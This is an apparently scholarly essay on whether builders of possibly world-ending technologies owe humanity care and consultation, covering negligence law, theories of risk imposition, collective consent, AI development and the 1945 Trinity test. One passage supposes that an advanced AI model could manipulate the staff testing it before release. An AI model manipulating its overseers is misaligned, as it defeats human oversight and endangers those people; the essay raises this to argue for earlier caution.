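# Whether builders of possibly world-ending technology owe humanity care and consultation

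## What a duty of care and a duty to engage the public would require

A few scientific and engineering projects have had, by someone's estimate, a chance of ending all human life. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project, America's wartime bomb programme, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People have since had similar fears about particle colliders, laboratory-made organisms, radio messages aimed at other civilisations, and advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these fears are much better founded than others, but in each case a few people make an irreversible decision and everyone alive bears the risk. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about what people owe to those they endanger, mostly with far smaller dangers in mind.

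In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares AI development to a taxi ride. A passenger is riding with two members of his family when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anybody would decline, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström objects that the heads of the leading AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. He adds that nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe and that the stakes are vastly larger, and he thinks all three differences make the companies' obligation heavier than the driver's. It is less obvious than he suggests that the larger stakes have this effect, since a widely used AI system might also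 do far more good than arriving five minutes early.

### Existential risk and the irreversible threshold

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A danger can be personal, local or global, and it can be endurable or terminal. Victims of an endurable danger could recover or cope, while a terminal one would destroy them or permanently cripple their prospects. For example, a life sentence is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom reserved the term existential risk for dangers that are both global and terminal, which would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover from it. Bostrom added that calling a disaster endurable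 does not make it acceptable.

He also counts the 1945 bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, even though physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. People making a decision have to judge risk by what they know at the time, and the people at the test site had not completely ruled out the disaster. If their obligations had depended on physics that was understood only later, they could not have known in time what those obligations were. A good outcome therefore does not show that the decision was careful.

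An irreversible threshold is a step after which nobody can prevent or undo the possible harm, and it can come before the harm itself. With a bomb, the two are a fraction of a second apart. A radio message sent into space travels at the speed of light, so its sender cannot call it back, though any consequences might be decades or centuries away. A self-replicating organism crosses the threshold when it escapes and spreads too far for anyone to collect, perhaps long before anybody falls ill.

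People disagree about where the threshold lies for AI. Häggström, following the evaluation organisation METR, points out that a company has to run a model internally to test it. A model good enough at manipulating people could start with the staff testing it. If so, waiting until the public launch to decide would be too late, even though a company can withdraw a product from sale.

Wherever the threshold lies, builders have to fulfil any duty before it is reached. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes largely by suffering them and then changing the rules. Bostrom argues that this method fails for existential risks because no one would be able to apply the lesson.

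### The duty of care

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* traces the legal version to an everyday idea, found in the kind of warning adults give children at playgrounds. In law, the duty falls under negligence, the careless injury of one person by another. Negligence is part of tort law, the branch of private law about wrongs that people can commit against each other without any contract between them.

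The most famous statement of who owes a duty of care, and to whom, comes from the House of Lords' *M'Alister (or Donoghue) (Pauper) Appellant; and Stevenson Respondent* (1932), which lawyers call Donoghue v Stevenson. In August 1928 a woman drank ginger beer from a bottle that a friend had bought for her. She alleged that it contained the decomposed remains of a snail, which nobody could have seen until most of the drink was gone, and that it made her ill. Because her friend had bought the bottle, she had no contract to rely on. Lord Atkin said that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that the person acting ought to have them in mind. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the woman's story was true. They decided that a manufacturer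 in that position owes a duty to the consumer, but did not decide whether this one had been careless.

On this account, whoever acts owes a duty to the people the act foreseeably endangers, even if they have never met. An Illinois court went further in 1964, saying that the duty "extends to remote and unknown persons", a passage quoted in CALI's *Negligence*, part of an American law casebook. Read at face value, those words would mean that a builder whose project might kill everyone owes everyone a duty of care. Lord Atkin's wording would give such a builder a stronger defence. He warned that the law's answer is narrower than morality's, and he spoke of harm that is "likely", which a one-in-a-million catastrophe is not, however clearly foreseen. How courts treat improbable disasters depends on the detailed law of negligence.

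A person breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. The test concerns conduct, so sincerity is no defence. In the leading case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a farmer heard that his hayrick might catch fire spontaneously. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. Likewise, a scientist's confidence that an experiment is safe does not settle whether the precautions were good enough. Reasonable precautions for a dangerous project might include searching for ways it could go wrong, having competent people with no stake in the answer check the calculations, and being willing to wait if they find a problem, though a builder can meet the duty in full and still cause harm.

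The legal and moral duties of care differ when nobody is harmed. Lord Atkin required the complainant to show an injury, so no pedestrian can claim damages in negligence from a driver who speeds through a crossing and hits nobody. Most people would still call the driver careless. Nearly every argument about existential risk concerns conduct of this kind, because the catastrophes have not occurred, so these arguments have to rely more on the moral duty.

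### Informing, consulting and obtaining agreement

A builder can take care in secret. The Manhattan Project assigned three physicists to study, as a precaution, whether the atmosphere could ignite, and the public heard nothing about it. A duty to engage the public is a separate obligation to the people who would bear the risk, and it comes in three strengths that writers on the subject easily confuse.

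The weakest form of a duty to engage the public is a duty to inform. For example, a water company that plans to shut off the supply notifies every household beforehand. The households can store water, but they have no say in whether the work goes ahead.

A duty to consult requires more, because people must be heard while their answers could still change the decision. A town council that wants to close a swimming pool, for example, must hold a meeting and listen to the swimmers before it sells the building, though it may still decide to close the pool.

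A duty to obtain agreement makes a refusal final. A surgeon does not operate on a competent patient who says no, even if the surgeon thinks the operation would help and may well be right.

A builder could owe the public information without owing it a veto. Informing people leaves the decision with whoever already held it, so it avoids two problems with requiring their consent. First, a single announcement can reach millions of people, but an agreement with each of them needs millions of answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, similarly, no driver could negotiate with everyone the driving might injure. Second, Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, notes that if every affected person had to consent, one refusal would stop any project that affects large numbers of people, and the technological progress that has created so much wealth would halt. If the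 project could override a few refusals, those who refused would face the risk without having consented, and the procedure would no longer be informed consent as doctors understand it.

Häggström wants collective consent, meaning agreement given for a population through a legitimate procedure rather than by each person. He thinks that for AI this would require democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject. He does not say which countries would hold these elections. The leading companies are mostly American, but the risk falls on everyone, so a vote in one country would leave out most of the people at risk.

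People warned that a test might ignite the atmosphere could not protect themselves from the fire, but they could try to influence the decision to run the test. Outside experts could look for mistakes in the risk estimate, and citizens could press their governments to intervene. Both take time, so a builder who announces the danger on the morning of the test has done very little. To be useful, a notice would have to come well before the irreversible step and explain the risk estimate and its weak points, because outsiders cannot check a bare assurance of safety.

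Sharing the proceeds is a separate matter. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed and from the demand that somebody control its risks, though they think both of those are probably justified too. A company that promises to spread its gains across the world may be answering the first claim, but it has not consulted anyone or made the technology safer by doing so.

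### Expected deaths

To compare a remote catastrophe with ordinary dangers, writers on risk often use expected deaths: the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Häggström works the sum for a hypothetical AI release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

Those 8,000 deaths are an average over many imagined repetitions of the release, in each of which either nobody dies or everybody does. The figure shows that a probability which sounds negligible may not be negligible when everyone's life is at stake. Häggström calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he does not declare such a release forbidden on the basis of this calculation alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply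 tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

The calculation also needs a probability, which for several of these projects is the hardest part, and it covers only one step at a time. Suppose each new AI system carried a 2% chance of extinction and some company judged that tolerable. Häggström observes that the next company could reason the same way about the next system, and that after a few dozen releases humanity would probably be extinct. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival drops below half at the 35th release.

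### Why nobody can pay afterwards

When negligence injures someone, the usual remedy is damages paid by the wrongdoer. Courts order the wrongdoer to stop only in a limited range of cases. Damages require a living claimant, a working court and a defendant who can pay. Extinction would remove all three, so a legal claim against the people who caused it would be worthless. Bostrom makes a related remark that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there would be no chance of collecting whether the bet won or lost.

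If the builder takes the risk and no disaster follows, nobody has been injured and there is nothing to compensate. Since extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim, the builder never pays damages for taking the risk, whichever way it turns out. An existential disaster that left survivors would be somewhat different, because they might be able to bring a claim, but money could not restore a future that humanity had permanently lost.

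Economists who study tort law see damages chiefly as an incentive, because a firm that expects to pay for its accidents will spend money on avoiding them. That incentive disappears for an accident that kills everyone, since no one would be left to collect damages. The builders would die too, which gives them a strong reason for caution apart from the courts. But each of them stands to lose one life, as everyone else does, while the profit or the credit for success goes largely to them. Some legal philosophers instead see damages as a way to make good a wrong. The late John Gardner compared the wrongdoer to someone who has promised to come to lunch at noon, is running late, and must still turn up at 12:15 because that is the next best thing. After an extinction there would be no next best thing to do, so builders must fulfill any duty of care or consultation beforehand.

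People who reject such duties, or want to keep them narrow, mainly raise four objections. The probability of disaster is too small to create any obligation. Some projects, especially in wartime, have to stay secret, and a public warning would also inform the enemy. Most people lack the training to judge the danger, so their opinions would add alarm without improving the decision. And if one group holds back, another will take the same step anyway.

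## Whether it is wrong to put others at risk without asking them

Häggström compares his taxi driver at the rising bridge with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the AI model GPT-5. Unlike the driver, who knew the odds of a crash, Altman had no reliable odds of a catastrophe.

Uncertainty about the odds could count for or against a release, because the true danger might be smaller than people fear. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before a release, that the risk is small. That seems fair, because the developer chose to create the risk and has the best access to the evidence. If outsiders had to prove the danger first, a company could protect itself by not looking for evidence of it.

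The stakes are harder to compare. If the jump has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, the expected number of deaths is 0.04. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be 10,000 times safer for each person, but the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which is 200,000 times as many. Which looks worse therefore depends on whether each person's own risk or the total number of expected deaths is what counts.

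Asking was also easy for the driver. His passengers could see the bridge, they had chosen to get into the taxi, and a refusal would have delayed the trip by five minutes. None of this is true of asking the world's population about a new technology.

Nobody can ask permission for every risk. Häggström says he would not object to a driving manoeuvre with a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of a fatal crash. He suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Anyone who would require only the driver to ask permission has to explain why the pedestrian is different.

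### Eight thousand deaths, scattered or all at once

Suppose a company sells a fuel additive all over the world, and the fumes kill one person in a million at random. About 8,000 people would die. If the deaths are independent of one another, the number would almost always fall between 7,700 and 8,300. Suppose another company switches on a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. Each person's risk is the same as with the additive, and so is the expected number of deaths. But the additive is practically certain to kill thousands of people, while the machine will almost certainly kill no one.

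Eight thousand deaths is not obviously too many, given that road traffic kills more than a million people a year and hardly anyone wants to abolish it, because almost everyone benefits from it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson doubts that the usual numerical model of risk captures everything essential. Multiplying a probability by a number of deaths leaves out who bears the risk, who benefits and who decided. Philosophers' theories of when it is wrong to impose risks differ mainly over which of these matters most.

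If the machine does no harm, it is not clear that its builder has wronged anyone. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) discusses a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun does not go off, and the friend never finds out. The friend has lost nothing but still seems to have a complaint. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, used the term "pure risk" for a risk that never turns into harm. Extinction would leave nobody to complain, so anyone who complains afterwards about a risk of extinction must be complaining about a pure risk.

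### Rights against risk

The sleeper might complain that he had a right not to be endangered. But if people have a right against every risk, however small, then people violate it constantly in ordinary life. Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, recounts a case of Thomson's in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. A right against all risk would forbid using the stove, and driving as well, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

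The obvious repair is to say that only large enough risks violate anyone's rights, but Robert Nozick (1974) could find no principled way to set the threshold. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a defence of strong individual rights and a minimal state, he considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and drawing a line at some fixed value. The tradition he was defending holds that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, so it recognises no minimum harm on which to base the line. A line at one penny would be too low, because if a life is worth more than $10,000, a one-in-a-million risk of death comes to more than a penny, and a long car journey would be over the line.

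The difficulty has persisted. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines the threshold and the alternative of allowing people to impose risks if they pay compensation. He finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems to defeat the right unless someone can say which threshold matters morally and why. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, asks how a merely possible harm could infringe anyone's rights. David McCarthy, by contrast, writing in the 1990s, thought it would be very surprising if the morality of risking harm had no important connection with the morality of harming, which is central to rights.

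A threshold would do little to rule out the extinction machine. Any threshold that permits a long drive also permits a one-in-a-million risk, and because rights belong to individuals, no one has a right against the total risk. Nozick noticed that risks can add up when many people each do something slightly dangerous to the same person. The machine is the reverse case, in which one act slightly endangers a great many people. If the only test is each person's risk, both the machine and the additive pass, and 8,000 people can die without anyone's rights being at issue.

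Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries to save the right against risk imposition by changing the idea of risk. Besides asking how probable a harm is, we can ask how abnormal it would be, meaning how much it would need a special explanation. If somebody fires a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet, and it kills someone, the death needs no special explanation. If a neighbour's toaster burns down the building, something must have gone wrong with it. That would help to explain why million-chamber roulette seems outrageous and making toast does not, even if the toast were more likely to kill. For a possibly world-ending machine, the test would depend on how the disaster could come about. A catastrophe would be highly abnormal if it required well-tested physics to be false, but not if it required only bad luck in a system its own designers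 do not understand.

Another way to adjust the right against risk is to make it depend on the person. A researcher at Stockholm University argues that the right is stricter for more cautious people, because their caution is evidence of how much they value what it protects. This is reasonable between two neighbours, but a builder who endangers everyone also endangers the most cautious people alive, and would have to satisfy them or explain why their rights can be overridden.

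Nozick also considered three ways society could treat a risky act: ban it, permit it if the actor compensates the people it actually harms, or permit it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Only the first and third options make sense for extinction, since a builder cannot compensate the dead. Suppose each person would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. Paying everyone alive would cost $80 billion, which a large company could conceivably raise, though Nozick warned that working out and delivering such payments would be enormously expensive too. Some people would also refuse any price, and paying them anyway would not mean they had agreed.

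Nozick's discussion of a similar case suggests that a builder who keeps a danger secret may still cause fear. He imagines attackers who compensate their victims immediately and bribe them to keep quiet. He argues that people who know their system permits such acts will be afraid anyway, and that without reports they cannot judge their chances. He also thought that society owes compensation to people it bars from normal activities for safety's sake, such as an epileptic who may not drive, but not to a manufacturer it stops from using an unusually dangerous process. On that view, a government that halted the machine would not have to pay its builder for the lost profits.

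### Risk as a fair exchange

Driving seems acceptable partly because the danger is mutual. Nozick reports a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to a system that lets everyone impose normal risks of death on everyone else, because each person gets the same freedom in return. Nozick objects that a child killed by a car never had the chance to drive.

Maheshwari and Nyholm summarise a related proposal by Hansson, in which exposing people to a risk is acceptable if and only if the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Hansson looks at what each person gains in return for bearing the risk, instead of trying to find a safe probability. For example, traffic endangers pedestrians who never drive, but they still benefit from ambulances and food deliveries.

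Hardly anyone can threaten the whole of humanity, so the risk from the machine is not mutual in the way the risk from driving is. Its builder would have to point to benefits, which might be large. Suppose the machine led to medicines that cut everyone's chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Each person's gain would then be ten times the one-in-a-million risk. A builder who could show this would have a strong case under Hansson's rule, and people who consider any gamble with extinction absurd tend to dismiss that case too quickly.

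But the gain has to reach each person who bears the risk, and many real projects would have trouble meeting that condition. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people have no access to the internet. Those people would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, but a product sold online would do much less for them. The rule would also let a builder go ahead without asking anyone, as long as the builder had correctly judged what was good for everyone.

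### What each person could reasonably reject

Under T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so a million people with mild headaches cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

Scanlon applies this to dangerous projects in a passage quoted in the online discussion *Risks and impositions*. He considers a principle that allows projects that risk serious harm, provided that the people running them take a certain level of care. Anyone injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject the principle, but people who benefit from such projects have a reason to reject anything much stricter. The argument is then about how much care is enough, which is close to the duty of care in negligence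 and does not by itself require anyone's consent.

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a vaccine spares a million children a painful illness but kills one of them, and nobody can tell beforehand which. After the event (ex post), the dead child's objection is far stronger than any other child's objection to being ill, so the vaccine seems to be forbidden. Before the event (ex ante), all the children may have reason to accept the vaccine, since each gets protection from the illness in exchange for a one-in-a-million risk of death. Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). This view avoids the paralysis of the ex post view, which on its face would also forbid roads because they are certain to kill somebody.

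Under ex ante contractualism, the additive and the machine are equally objectionable. Each person can complain only of a one-in-a-million risk, about that of a long car journey, and the eight billion complaints cannot be added together. A fairly modest benefit to each person could outweigh that person's complaint. Of these theories, ex ante contractualism is the builder's best defence.

Judging ex post gives a stranger result, because it leads to one of two conclusions that few people would accept. The additive is certain to leave victims with the strongest possible objection, while the machine will almost certainly leave none. If unlikely objections count for less, the machine's risk of extinction comes out about a million times better than the additive's scattered deaths. If they count in full, the machine is forbidden, but so is every other activity that might kill someone.

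### Being at someone else's mercy

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving taxis and throwing rocks at them. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of the test. Maheshwari and Nyholm take the case from the *New York Times*. They add that companies had moved their testing from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and that no procedure required the companies to consult residents. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family's complaint is about power as well as injury.

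Maheshwari and Nyholm base their account on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Its proponents call people dominated, and so unfree, when someone else can interfere with their choices at will and with impunity. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because the master could. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can dominate people in the same way, by making their safety depend on a decision they cannot control.

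If Maheshwari and Nyholm are right, a low probability of harm is not much of a defence, and neither is the master's good nature. The builder of the machine also could not defend himself by saying that he would die along with everyone else, since they say that two drunk drivers on the same road dominate each other even though they are equally exposed. They also think it matters how hard a risk is to escape. A learner who distrusts a swimming coach can find another one, but nobody can move away from a risk to the whole planet.

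The account faces the same difficulty as the right against risk. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park also endangers strangers without their consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that there is some reason not to throw it, but the benefits of play outweigh that reason, whereas the possible benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the complaint in Chandler. That is plausible, but it means that risks and benefits must again be compared, and a builder who promises to cure cancer will say that his benefits outweigh the complaint too.

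The domination theory explains better than the others why people want to be asked. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that someone can accept compensation and remain dominated, because others still have the power to impose the next risk. They favour giving the people at risk a role in the decision, so that they can object, make proposals and hold the decision-makers to account. This would be consultation that could affect the decision. It would not guarantee safety, since an accountable assembly could still vote to take the risk. The theory they draw on also concerns relations between adults, so it leaves out children, who are roughly a quarter of the people the technology might kill. They accept that endangering a baby must be wrong for some other reason.

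### When the stake is humanity itself

The arguments from rights, exchange, contractualism and domination all start from the claims one person can make against another. None of them gives special weight to the possibility that the technology might end the human species. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this possibility settled the matter. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that no one may ever gamble with humanity's existence. Individuals may risk their own lives, and a leader may sometimes risk much of what belongs to others to avert a terrible threat, though not merely to improve a tolerable life. But Jonas held that humanity has no right to commit suicide, so nobody may take that risk on its behalf.

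Jonas's rule forbids the machine even if the machine would probably do enormous good. It does not apply to the additive, which would kill 8,000 people and might be monstrous, because humanity would continue. But pedestrians also have some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, so the rule, read literally, forbids crossing the street. Excluding such fanciful possibilities again requires finding a threshold, a problem that also arises in the dispute over particle colliders. The rule also gives little guidance when every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of extinction.

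Derek Parfit gave a different reason for treating extinction as special. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and most of human history might still lie ahead.

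For those who accept this, the sum changes a great deal. Häggström takes from Bostrom a conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people on Earth, and multiplies it by the same one-in-a-million chance:

10,000,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000,000,000.

He calls the result an expected death toll of 10 billion, although most of the people counted would never have been born. On these figures the machine is more than a million times worse than the additive.

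Many philosophers do not accept the argument that extinction is worse because it would prevent future people from being born. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it might cause, and not because of the births it would prevent. Contractualists have a similar difficulty with the argument, since people who never exist cannot object to anything. Using Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that humans settle other galaxies or live as computer simulations, Häggström finds that even a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of extinction can mean trillions of expected deaths. That again raises the question of whether even crossing the street is acceptable. He has some sympathy with the argument but now considers it an impractical detour. If AI might kill everyone alive within a few years,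 people hardly need to think about the distant future to want to prevent it.

He is right that the case for caution does not depend on counting future generations when the risk is high. At a risk of one in a million, future generations matter more, because without counting them the machine's expected death toll is less than 1% of the number of people killed in traffic each year.

### Who could consent for eight billion people

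A patient who refuses an operation mostly affects themselves, and the surgeon can still treat others who consent. An extinction risk cannot be confined to the people who agree to it, so if everyone's consent were required, a single refusal would have to stop the project. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance of all eight billion agreeing would be about 1 in 3,000.

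Hansson's dilemma is a choice between giving each person put at risk a veto, which would stop every large project, and using a procedure that, in his words as quoted by Häggström, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". The dilemma applies even to projects that are not especially dangerous, since a bridge or a vaccination programme would also fail to get everyone's consent if it affected enough people.

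Häggström thinks the closest comparison to deploying superhuman AI may be geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, and he refers to a 2016 paper by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong on whether people could consent to it. One method would be to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and nobody could opt out. Cremer and Kemp warn that a war or a solar flare might stop the spraying, and the warming it had masked would then arrive all at once. Consent given at the start would therefore commit people not yet born to keeping the system going.

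Geoengineering also shows that a universal veto is flawed, because it can itself impose risks on people without their consent. A farmer whose land is drying out may want the cooling as badly as somebody else fears it. If one objector can stop the programme, the farmer has to bear the risk of a hotter climate without having agreed to it. Blocking AI would impose a similar risk if AI really would cure diseases, although a delay, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

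Häggström thinks that AI companies still need collective consent, partly for reasons unrelated to extinction. Even if their plans succeed, he expects them to severely disrupt the labour market and transform every part of society, and he thinks it would be unjust to impose this on people without a democratic decision. He also cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants AI development to slow down. These polls are some evidence that people would not consent, but they fall well short of the informed vote he asks for.

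Collective consent lets a majority decide, so a single objector cannot block the decision. A majority can legitimately raise taxes on people who voted against the increase, but it is much less clear that 51% may stake the lives of the other 49%. Most constitutions restrict what majorities can do to individuals for similar reasons. Jonas would go further and say that even a unanimous vote could not authorise the gamble. The best argument for collective consent is the more modest one that some decision will be made anyway, and a fair public procedure gives the people at risk more control over it than a company board does.

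Cremer and Kemp defend such procedures. They define democracy as equal decision-making power for a varied population, which deliberates and then holds something like a vote, and they recommend citizens' assemblies and surveys. They give two practical arguments. The first is that large, varied groups make better judgements than small groups of experts, according to models by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page and work by the political theorist Hélène Landemore. The second is that voters are unlikely to tolerate reckless plans that could kill them.

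The argument from better judgement is the weaker of the two. A group that is good at solving problems in a model may still have no idea whether a chain reaction will spread. Citizens are better placed to say what chance of disaster they would accept, and for what benefit, once specialists have estimated the chance and explained how they might be wrong. As for restraint, Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and make wars less likely. But they also describe how the United States, despite its free elections, used the nuclear threat to justify secrecy and to give the president alone the power to launch an attack.

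Cremer and Kemp's more original objection is to how Bostrom defines the danger. He counts the loss of humanity's potential alongside extinction, and by potential he largely means the potential for advanced technology. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp attribute this to a combination of beliefs that few people share: that humans should go on to become something better than human, that the total quantity of happiness is what matters, and that the far future outweighs the present. They admit that their evidence about public opinion is thin. It consists largely of surveys of philosophers and of transhumanists, people who favour enhancing the species through technology. But it would be surprising if most people thought a future without major technological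 progress was as bad as extinction.

This definition of existential risk affects what voters would be asked to agree to. A builder who accepts it can describe a refusal to build as an existential risk too, so that the public seems to be choosing between two catastrophes. Many voters would think they were choosing between a chance of extinction and life continuing roughly as it is. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from which futures are desirable. Anyone drafting a ballot on a dangerous technology would also have to separate the two, and let voters decide which futures they want.

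## The first atomic bomb test, 1945

The Manhattan Project set off the first nuclear explosion, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, without a public vote. Physicists had first feared three years earlier that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, worked with a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California. A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller, a member of the group, was also interested in a fusion bomb, in which a fission explosion would heat light nuclei until they merged and released still more energy. But air and seawater contain many light nuclei too.

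In a 1991 interview printed in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Hans Bethe recalled that before he headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, Teller came in one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into other nuclei and release energy. If that energy made more nitrogen react, the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan by train and tell Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the project's Chicago laboratory.

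Bethe meanwhile checked the calculations. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, and he found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would overcome that repulsion and react. By his account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, adds that a runaway explosion had looked possible only because Teller had made such pessimistic assumptions.

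Bethe was recalling this almost fifty years later, and by then he thought the whole idea was nonsense. Compton remembered less certainty. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer had decided that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Physicists still had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the test took place.

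### Why the air does not burn

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces heat, so they compared the two rates for a mass of extremely hot air.

Most of the heat would come from the fusion of nitrogen, the main component of air. The physicists assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), roughly two million times as much energy as burning a molecule of natural gas. Since nobody had measured how often such fusions happen, in one version of the calculation they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. They also assumed that all the energy stayed where it was released, although some of it would escape.

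Against this they set the energy lost as radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent enough to these X-rays that most of them escape and take their energy with them. The authors called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy released by fusion.

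If the factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, is above 1, the reaction dies out. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, even under the pessimistic assumptions. But it shrank as the air got hotter, and near 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees) the losses were less than three times the gains.

No bomb comes close to that temperature. Wiescher and Langanke say that nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times cooler. The hot region would also have to be large, because the fast particles from each fusion would escape a small one before heating it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would require fissioning roughly 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

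They also considered a future fusion bomb, which might be much more powerful. In a very large fireball, X-rays would hit hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy. The physicists expected this process, called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton, to put out the fire after it had spread a few hundred metres at most.

They nevertheless concluded that they could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn. They warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive fallout. Because the argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it, they called further work "highly desirable".

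Häggström compares this ending with a similar caveat in OpenAI's report on its GPT-4 model. He writes as though the project went ahead with Trinity despite the warning, but the warning came a year after the test. His broader point still holds, because the physicists probably knew less in 1945 than in 1946. Teller told his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing at the time that a fusion bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to make Trinity look riskier by comparison.

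In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator and ran the missing experiments. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than assumed in LA-602. By then the United States had exploded many more bombs.

### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for a Sunday magazine in 1959, after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Compton, she wrote, would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the limit works out as:

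2,300,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 6,900 expected deaths.

That number is small by the standards of the war. According to Ord, the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 100,000 people in a single day. Anyone who counted only expected deaths among the living, and believed the bomb would end the war even slightly sooner, could easily have accepted Compton's limit.

Compton does not seem to have reasoned this way. In the same article he says it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. If he meant that literally, he should have rejected a three-in-a-million chance as well. Germany had also surrendered in May, before the test, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative.

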